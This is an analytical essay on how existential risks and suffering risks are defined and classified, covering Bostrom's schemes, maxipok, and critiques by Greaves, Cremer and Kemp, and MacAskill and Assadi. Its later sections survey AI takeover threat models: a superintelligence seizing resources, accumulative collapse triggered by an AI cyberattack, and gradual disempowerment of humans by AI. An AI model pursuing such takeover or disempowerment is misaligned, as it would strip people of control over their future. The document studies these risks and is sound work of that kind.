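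Daniel argued that such suffering does not require cruelty. The first sentient machines might be unable to say that they were in pain. A superintelligence whose goal had nothing to do with suffering might run simulations of sentient beings for information, or build workers that learn through pain. Rival powers might also threaten to cause suffering to get what they wanted. He concluded that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence. His examples make the danger more plausible, but they don't support a comparison this precise, since he gave no probability for either. His argument also assumes that digital minds can suffer, which some philosophers doubt.

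### Are these existential risks?

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Althaus and Gloor had separated the two a year earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They worked from Bostrom's 2002 definition rather than the grid, and objected that the definition grouped vast suffering with extinction and mere failure to reach one's potential.

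In their example, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This is far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, yet there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. For anyone who thinks the happiness counts, humanity has lost almost none of its potential, so the event is an s-risk but not an existential risk.

Daniel's text, in a passage revised in 2019, accepts that there may be such cases. If a quarter of the universe were filled with suffering and three-quarters with happiness, some people would regard this as humanity's full potential and others as a disaster. Which view is right depends on how much happiness, if any, could make up for the suffering.

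The categories also differ in whether the harm must be permanent. Greaves imagined a sadist who, before dying, creates an enormous number of people in this century who all live in torment. The victims leave no descendants, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss of value could equal that from extinction, but humanity still has its future. Greaves included the word "permanent" in the preferred definition partly to exclude such cases, which she considered unrealistic. The victims' suffering would still count as an astronomical suffering outcome.

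So suffering risks only partly overlap with existential risks. On most views of value, a universe in which misery outweighs happiness for ever is both, and it would usually be a flawed realization in the 2013 scheme. A brief episode of mass torture, or a small miserable minority in a very large and happy population, may be only a suffering risk. The grid doesn't show this because it puts s-risks in one corner, as if the worst severity always came with the widest scope.

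Maxipok considers only the probability of an OK outcome, so it does not distinguish extinction from a worse fate. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of an OK outcome, an 8 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of a universe full of torture. A safeguard that shut everything down in the third case would replace the torture with extinction. The chance of an OK outcome would still be 90 per cent, so maxipok gives no reason to build the safeguard. An expected-value calculation does give a reason. If an OK outcome is worth 100, extinction 0 and the torture minus 100, the safeguard raises the expected value from 88 to 90.

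Conversely, a shelter that saved people from a pandemic would reduce the risk of extinction but do little to improve the lives of those who came later. The Center on Long-Term Risk compared such work to buying lottery tickets for all the futures that might follow, including the worst ones. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how much happiness the future will hold and how much suffering that happiness can outweigh. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) likewise weighed astronomical suffering against extinction because measures that reduce one risk may increase another. Althaus and Gloor recommended that people who care mostly about suffering cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction, and some work on AI safety should help with both goals.

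Greaves's approach also poses a problem for anyone with strongly suffering-focused values. For simplicity, it uses premature extinction as the standard for how bad an existential catastrophe must be. If extinction would be only slightly bad, or even good, an outcome could be as bad as extinction without being a disaster. Greaves acknowledged that people with such values would need a different benchmark, but left open what it should be.

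### Torres on the definition and the grid

In a 2015 essay for IEET, Torres had criticised the 2008 version of the scheme on its own terms. The "transgenerational" row of the 2008 grid covers all generations that could ever exist. Ageing, already awkward for the 2002 grid, seems to fit the existential box because it will kill people in every generation if nobody ever cures it. But a species whose members age can still have a magnificent future.

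Bostrom's later grid puts ageing one row lower, which makes sense if people eventually cure it. If they never do, ageing is both pan-generational and crushing, so it belongs in the existential box. The best reply is that Bostrom offered the grid as a rough diagram, and that readers should use the definition to judge hard cases. Under the definition, ageing is an existential catastrophe only if it deprives humanity of most of its potential.

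Torres's case of the fanatical uploads that kill everyone and then live happily is harder to answer. Measuring expected value does not help, because the killers' descendants may have as much well-being as their victims' descendants would have had. Adding sentience to the definition does not help either, since the uploads are presumably sentient. A defender of the definition has to either say that the massacre was a monstrous crime but not an existential catastrophe, or agree with Torres that it matters whose future it is.

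### Whose potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) made a broader criticism of the values behind the scheme. They called Bostrom's framework the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs: that people should explore posthuman ways of living, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that an action's effects on the distant future often matter most. They argued that few people hold all three, so a definition based on them cannot represent humanity as a whole.

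In their best example, Cremer and Kemp compare two futures that the 2013 scheme counts as existential catastrophes: a nuclear war that kills everyone, and a plateau in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They thought most people would find it strange to treat these as morally equivalent.

The example exposes a weakness even though Bostrom called the classes comparable in seriousness, not equivalent. The plateau counts as a catastrophe only to someone who greatly values the vast populations and longer lives that it rules out. Ord's classification reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. "Dystopia" sounds wrong for a fair and sustainable world, but under his definition such a world could still destroy humanity's long-term potential.

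The evidence that the underlying values are rare is suggestive but not very strong. Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. They also cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. The second survey covered only members of one organisation, so it doesn't show how many other people share some of their views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that nobody knows how the wider public would answer, and they called for more surveys and public deliberation. They granted that an unpopular view may be correct, but argued that relying on one such view alone is risky.

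They overstated Bostrom's position when they wrote that he considered anything short of the full exploration of options and "the full exploitation of available matter" a failure. He counted a civilization as a success if it realized "a reasonably large part" of its potential before physical limits ended it, and a flawed realization counted as a failure only if it was dismal, not just imperfect.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains a partial reply. He wrote that someone who thinks informed democratic deliberation should decide public policy would support reducing existential risk if, as he found plausible, most people came to favour it after reflection. This would hold even if future people had no say. The reply is a good one for extinction, since most people presumably want their species to survive, but it doesn't show that they would also spend money to escape a happy plateau.

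His argument for keeping options open is stronger, because a permanent plateau would stop descendants, who may judge better than we do, from choosing their future. But it supports leaving people able to develop further, not a duty to do so. Rushing towards maturity could also close off options.

Cremer and Kemp also worried that attempts to prevent existential risks could do more harm than good. Bostrom agreed at least in part, warning that people could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that this might increase existential risk overall. They disagree about whether the framework makes such abuses more likely. It probably does make them easier to justify, even with warnings attached, because it gives almost unlimited weight to small reductions in risk.

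Cremer and Kemp wanted to keep values from distorting the science, so they proposed studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures would be good. Greaves discussed a similar idea, a definition with no evaluative terms, and found that the only existing definition that qualified was extinction. She suggested a compromise in which researchers use value judgements to decide which scenarios are worth studying, then analyse those scenarios in more neutral terms.

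That division of labour works much better for some outcomes than for others. Scientists can estimate whether a war would kill everyone, or whether survivors could rebuild, without agreeing on what makes a future good. They can also study how a world government might make itself permanent, but they can't call it a dystopia without deciding what is wrong with it. A strictly descriptive version of Ord's scheme would therefore keep extinction and unrecoverable collapse but lose the class that contains tyranny, a world of unfeeling machines and most of the fates worse than extinction.

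## Gradual loss of control and partly good futures

In 2013 Bostrom stopped using speed to classify existential risks. Several writers on artificial intelligence have since argued that speed matters a great deal, because people who expect a sudden takeover by a superintelligence may overlook slower ways of losing control.

### Small failures and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished sudden, "decisive" risks from gradual, "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a superintelligence's takeover kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many less serious disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

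Kasirzadeh compared the two using systems analysis, which studies how a change in one part of a network affects the rest. A decisive catastrophe has one source, a superintelligence connected to nearly everything. Each resource it acquires helps it acquire more, and nothing else is strong enough to stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems do limited damage to different parts of society, and the damage in one part makes others more fragile. For instance, unemployment might make people angrier, and therefore easier for propaganda to divide. As society loses its ability to repair itself, each new disruption becomes more likely to cause another.

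Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Criminals can use internet-connected household devices to attack power and communication networks. Civilization survives these problems for a while.

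Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause financial markets to crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The cyberattack triggers the collapse, but the years of decline may account for most of the danger. Suppose an attack on this scale has a 20 per cent chance of happening in a given decade. If a healthy society has a 0.1 per cent chance of never recovering from it, the total risk is 0.02 per cent. If earlier damage raises that chance to 10 per cent, the total risk is 2 per cent, a hundred times higher, even though an attack is no more likely.

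The example explains how civilization might collapse, but it explains less well why nobody would rebuild it. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past collapses were not permanent, and replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weak reason to expect it to be permanent. Bostrom's doubts about permanent collapse apply here too.

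Kasirzadeh treated Bostrom as a leading representative of the decisive view. Bostrom's examples of superintelligence mostly fit that view, but his definitions never required a single event, and his 2002 classification included a class for gradual losses. Her criticism applies better to Ord, who wrote that an existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Ord's wording still allows for a slow decline that becomes irreversible at some point, though people might not notice when it does.

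### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a process that needs no attack or rebellion. Every AI system might do what its owner asked, and people could still permanently lose control of their future. The researchers also made the case in *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The process works roughly as follows:

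1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every job, including management. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and governments that rely on people fall behind their rivals.
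3. People lose their wages, and with them their power as consumers and strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like some governments that live on oil. Automated police and soldiers also make a revolt less of a threat.
4. Culture becomes less dependent on people. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it used to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive much longer.
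5. Losses in one area weaken the defences in another. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. The government can tax AI to support people without jobs, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on them.
6. Eventually people can no longer change course, even if most of them want to.

Kulveit and colleagues called the milder result *relative disempowerment*. People might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if people began with all of the income, and their total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 2 per cent. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

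The argument resembles Bostrom's argument about the hobbyists, who grow richer but lose their share of the total. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2002 passage on the erosion of core values as a forerunner of their own. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. That essay also uses the word "whimper", describing misaligned AI that leads to humanity "going out with a whimper".

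However, gradual disempowerment is not always a whimper in Bostrom's sense, because people could lose their influence before any posthuman civilization arises. If the AI economy counts as posthuman, as Bostrom's corrected note on superintelligence suggests, the whimper class fits well. Otherwise, if people survive, the result is a crunch.

Under the 2013 scheme, the result is a flawed realization if the AI economy reaches technological maturity and then wastes nearly everything. It is an ephemeral realization, a type of flawed realization, if people still have enough influence at maturity to make good use of the technology but are already bound to lose that influence.

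A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Under Bostrom's 2002 wording, that could still count as a "relatively sudden disaster".

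### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat people almost as onlookers. He argued that they describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expected that if AI made many people poorer, a resistance movement would form against those whose jobs and wealth depended on AI.

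He also doubted that the loss of influence would be uniform worldwide. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies much more tightly, so AI might spread at different speeds and with different effects.

This criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments only respond with more of it. Kulveit's group discusses revolt and expects an AI-powered state to prevent it. People would presumably have years to organise before such a state existed. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A country that successfully protected its workers might also fall behind less careful rivals, and the gradual disempowerment argument relies on this pressure.

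Jedlička also suggested that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he called a "social singularity", before the technology arrived. A slow loss of influence could then end in a sudden war, so it is hard to tell from how a process begins how quickly it will end.

### Three ways for humanity to lose its future

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint dated 8 October 2026, distinguishes three outcomes that people often conflate when discussing AI. *Human extinction* means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. *Irreversible civilizational collapse* means that people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a civilization with a viable future. *Permanent human disempowerment* means that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and any realistic way to regain it, even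 if they are numerous and prosperous.

The list resembles Ord's, but its last outcome is a loss of power instead of a dystopia, which makes a pleasant world run by machines easier to classify. Such a world is an existential catastrophe only if the loss of power drastically reduces humanity's potential, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether it does is partly a value judgement.

They put speed into the route to an outcome and not into the outcome itself. An outcome can follow a worldwide catastrophe or arrive without one, through the gradual transfer of decisions to machines. The total probability therefore has two parts:

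P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and 20 per cent of such catastrophes end in one of the three outcomes. The chance of reaching one of those outcomes through a catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of gradual and permanent disempowerment, the total risk is 5 per cent, and anyone who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

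The three outcomes can overlap, unlike Bostrom's 2013 classes. For example, survivors of a machine takeover might lose both their civilization and their influence. If the chance of irreversible collapse is 4 per cent, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 5 per cent, and the chance of both is 2 per cent, then the chance of at least one is 7 per cent, not 9.

The biological definition of extinction simplifies one old dispute, since *Homo sapiens* can be extinct even if intelligent machines survive. But Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential only because they assume it would end humanity's prospects. They say anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

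### Speed as a property of causes

The table shows where these possibilities fall in Bostrom's schemes, assuming that the process starts before technological maturity and that the machines create little of value.

| What happens | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization collapses and the survivors never rebuild it | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse |
| People live comfortably but permanently lose their influence | Crunch, shriek or whimper | Flawed realization or plateauing |
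| People slowly die out while an AI economy expands to maturity | Shriek or whimper | Flawed realization, or human extinction if machines do not count as humanity |
| People slowly die out and the machines fail before maturity | No class, or whimper if the machines were posthuman | Human extinction |
| Everyone dies suddenly and no machines survive | Bang | Human extinction |

The scenarios in the last two rows both end with an empty planet. Grouping them together, as the 2013 scheme does, seems right if the purpose is to describe what humanity has lost.

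Speed matters much more to people who want to prevent the loss, because sudden and gradual losses call for different measures. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommended centralised controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wanted many separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they found. Kulveit's group suggested tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

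A classification of causes can include such differences without changing the classes of outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small changes can add up to a disproportionately large effect. In its example, AI takes over most paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy therefore has to come after companies deploy the technology, for example by making sure that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

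### How flawed is too flawed?

Under relative disempowerment, people might lose control of most of the future but keep a valuable part of it. Bostrom did not say how much of the possible value humanity must lose for a realization to be "dismally" flawed. A future with 1 per cent of the possible value would presumably count, and one with 95 per cent would not, but it is unclear whether one with 40 per cent would.

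In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued that partly good futures undermine maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose the future has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 50 per cent chance of being worth 40 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 50. There is only enough money for one of two projects. A safety project would move 5 percentage points of probability from 0 to 40, raising the expected value to 52. An improvement project would move 10 points from 40 to 100, raising it to 56. If only the future worth 0 counts as an existential catastrophe, maxipok favours the safety project, even though the improvement project would add more expected value.

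| | Expected value | Chance of an OK outcome if 40 is OK | Chance of an OK outcome if 40 is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 50 | 80% | 30% |
| Safety project | 52 | 85% | 30% |
| Improvement project | 56 | 80% | 40% |

The improvement project does more good, but the safety project ranks higher under maxipok if a future worth 40 counts as OK. Counting 40 as a catastrophe corrects this mistake, but then a project that turned every worthless future into one worth 40 would have no value under maxipok, because it would not raise the chance of an OK outcome. That project would add 8 to the expected value, more than the improvement project. Wherever the threshold is, maxipok gives no weight to improvements that don't cross it.

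The difficulty disappears if every future is worth either 0 or 100, because the only way to raise the expected value is then to raise the chance of an OK outcome. MacAskill and Assadi called this assumption "Dichotomy". More precisely, the assumption is that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can lead to a future outside those clusters.

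They divided the effect of any action into two parts. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b means doing nothing useful, and x means taking the action.

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs, and maxipok leaves it out.

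In their example, governments could form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce diversity and make life more authoritarian, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the added safety would raise its value by 1 point and the other changes would lower it by 5. Under maxipok, governments should still form the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is far from a catastrophe.

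MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom accepting part of this. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously. They therefore disagree mainly about which of these descriptions is more accurate.

### Three defences of an all-or-nothing future

Bostrom's own defence was that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, because its members would discover what was good and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi compared this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough.

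They replied with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Great wealth would not necessarily help. People who already have everything they want for themselves might spend their remaining wealth on doing good, but they might also compete to be the richest person alive or build endless temples to a favourite god.

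A different defence is that a nearly perfect future might be easy to achieve. Most people would probably not risk a restored Earth with a hundred billion happy, free people, no war and very little suffering for a tiny chance of something even better. This suggests that value has an upper limit and that such a world is close to it. If so, almost any decent civilization that survived would get most of the possible value.

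The limit would have to lie in a fairly narrow range, however. If it were too high, many futures would fall well short of it, and if it were too low, the world would already be near it and have little to gain from a long future. There is also no obvious limit on how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimated that there are about 10²² reachable star systems. If one happy solar system provides nearly all the possible good, but each additional system of torture adds as much harm as the last, even a tiny chance of torture everywhere could outweigh all the good. Extinction might then be better than survival, so the limit would not support maxipok.

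The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. A civilization that failed to find it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant life seemed. Some evidence supports this. Dostoevsky wrote that he would give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks, and in one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

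Other evidence points the other way. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also asked readers to compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with a gamble that gives a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. They expected most people to prefer the guaranteed years, or at least to hesitate, but this might be because people can't imagine what the best experience would be like. They remained agnostic about this defence.

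The important question is how people are likely to use resources, and many will be trying to do something worthwhile. The fact that almost all possible uses of matter are worthless does not settle this question, just as a car company still produces cars even though almost all possible arrangements of metal are not working cars.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi then gave two reasons to doubt Dichotomy even if one of these defences is partly right. Different groups might control different parts of space. If one group controlled 40 per cent of the resources and used them perfectly, while everyone else wasted theirs, the future would be worth 40 out of 100. A group with good values could win a larger or smaller share, so the future's value could lie anywhere between the extremes.

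The other reason is that nobody knows which theory of value is correct or how future societies will develop. If someone gives equal weight to a theory on which futures are all-or-nothing and one on which they vary smoothly, the combined forecast includes plenty of middling futures. A defender of the all-or-nothing theory could reply that it should get more weight because the best futures are far better if it is true. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to theories with more extreme claims, with no clear limit.

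MacAskill and Assadi thought that values or institutions becoming effectively permanent this century was at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly and check later versions against a backup, and settlers who claimed distant star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely. These possibilities count against one argument for maxipok, that most changes fade over time and so only a catastrophe affects the distant future. And if changes did fade, even a tyranny expected to be permanent would end, so the right rule would be to prevent extinction, not to follow maxipok.

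### A strict principle or a rule of thumb?

Readers who replied to the argument online disagreed about what it had refuted. One pointed out that maxipok is a heuristic, which cannot be true or false, and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules that people might actually follow. MacAskill and Assadi had tested a strict version, in which any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk, at least in the most important decisions. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb from the start, so he need not accept the strict version.

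This reply is right, but the world government example shows only that following maxipok can be a mistake, not that it usually is. Whether it usually is depends on how likely middling futures are. Suppose the chances of futures worth 0, 40 and 100 were 20, 5 and 75 per cent. Turning every middling future into an excellent one would add only 3 to the expected value, while turning every worthless one into an excellent one would add 20. Maxipok would then be a good guide, even though Dichotomy was false.

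The same reader proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. Most such changes would then be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. The weaker version seems more plausible than the strict one, but it is still a claim about the distant future, and very little evidence supports it.

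Another reply accepted that resources might be divided but drew the opposite conclusion. If thousands of independent groups settled space, good and bad societies might average out, and nobody today could do much to change the average. Preventing extinction before the groups set out would then matter most. The argument is weaker if there are only a few groups, because the balance between them could depend heavily on early decisions.

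Another argument for maxipok is political. China, Russia and the United States might agree not to destroy the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. MacAskill and Assadi proposed a broader focus on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This covers more of what matters, but rival governments would find it harder to agree on.

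Gradual disempowerment shows why the exact threshold for a "dismal" flaw matters less to an expected-value calculation than to Bostrom's classes. Suppose people keep control of a tenth of the reachable resources and use them perfectly, while machines waste the rest. If the best possible future is worth 100, this one is worth 10. Securing another tenth for people would add 10, whether or not the flaw counts as dismal.
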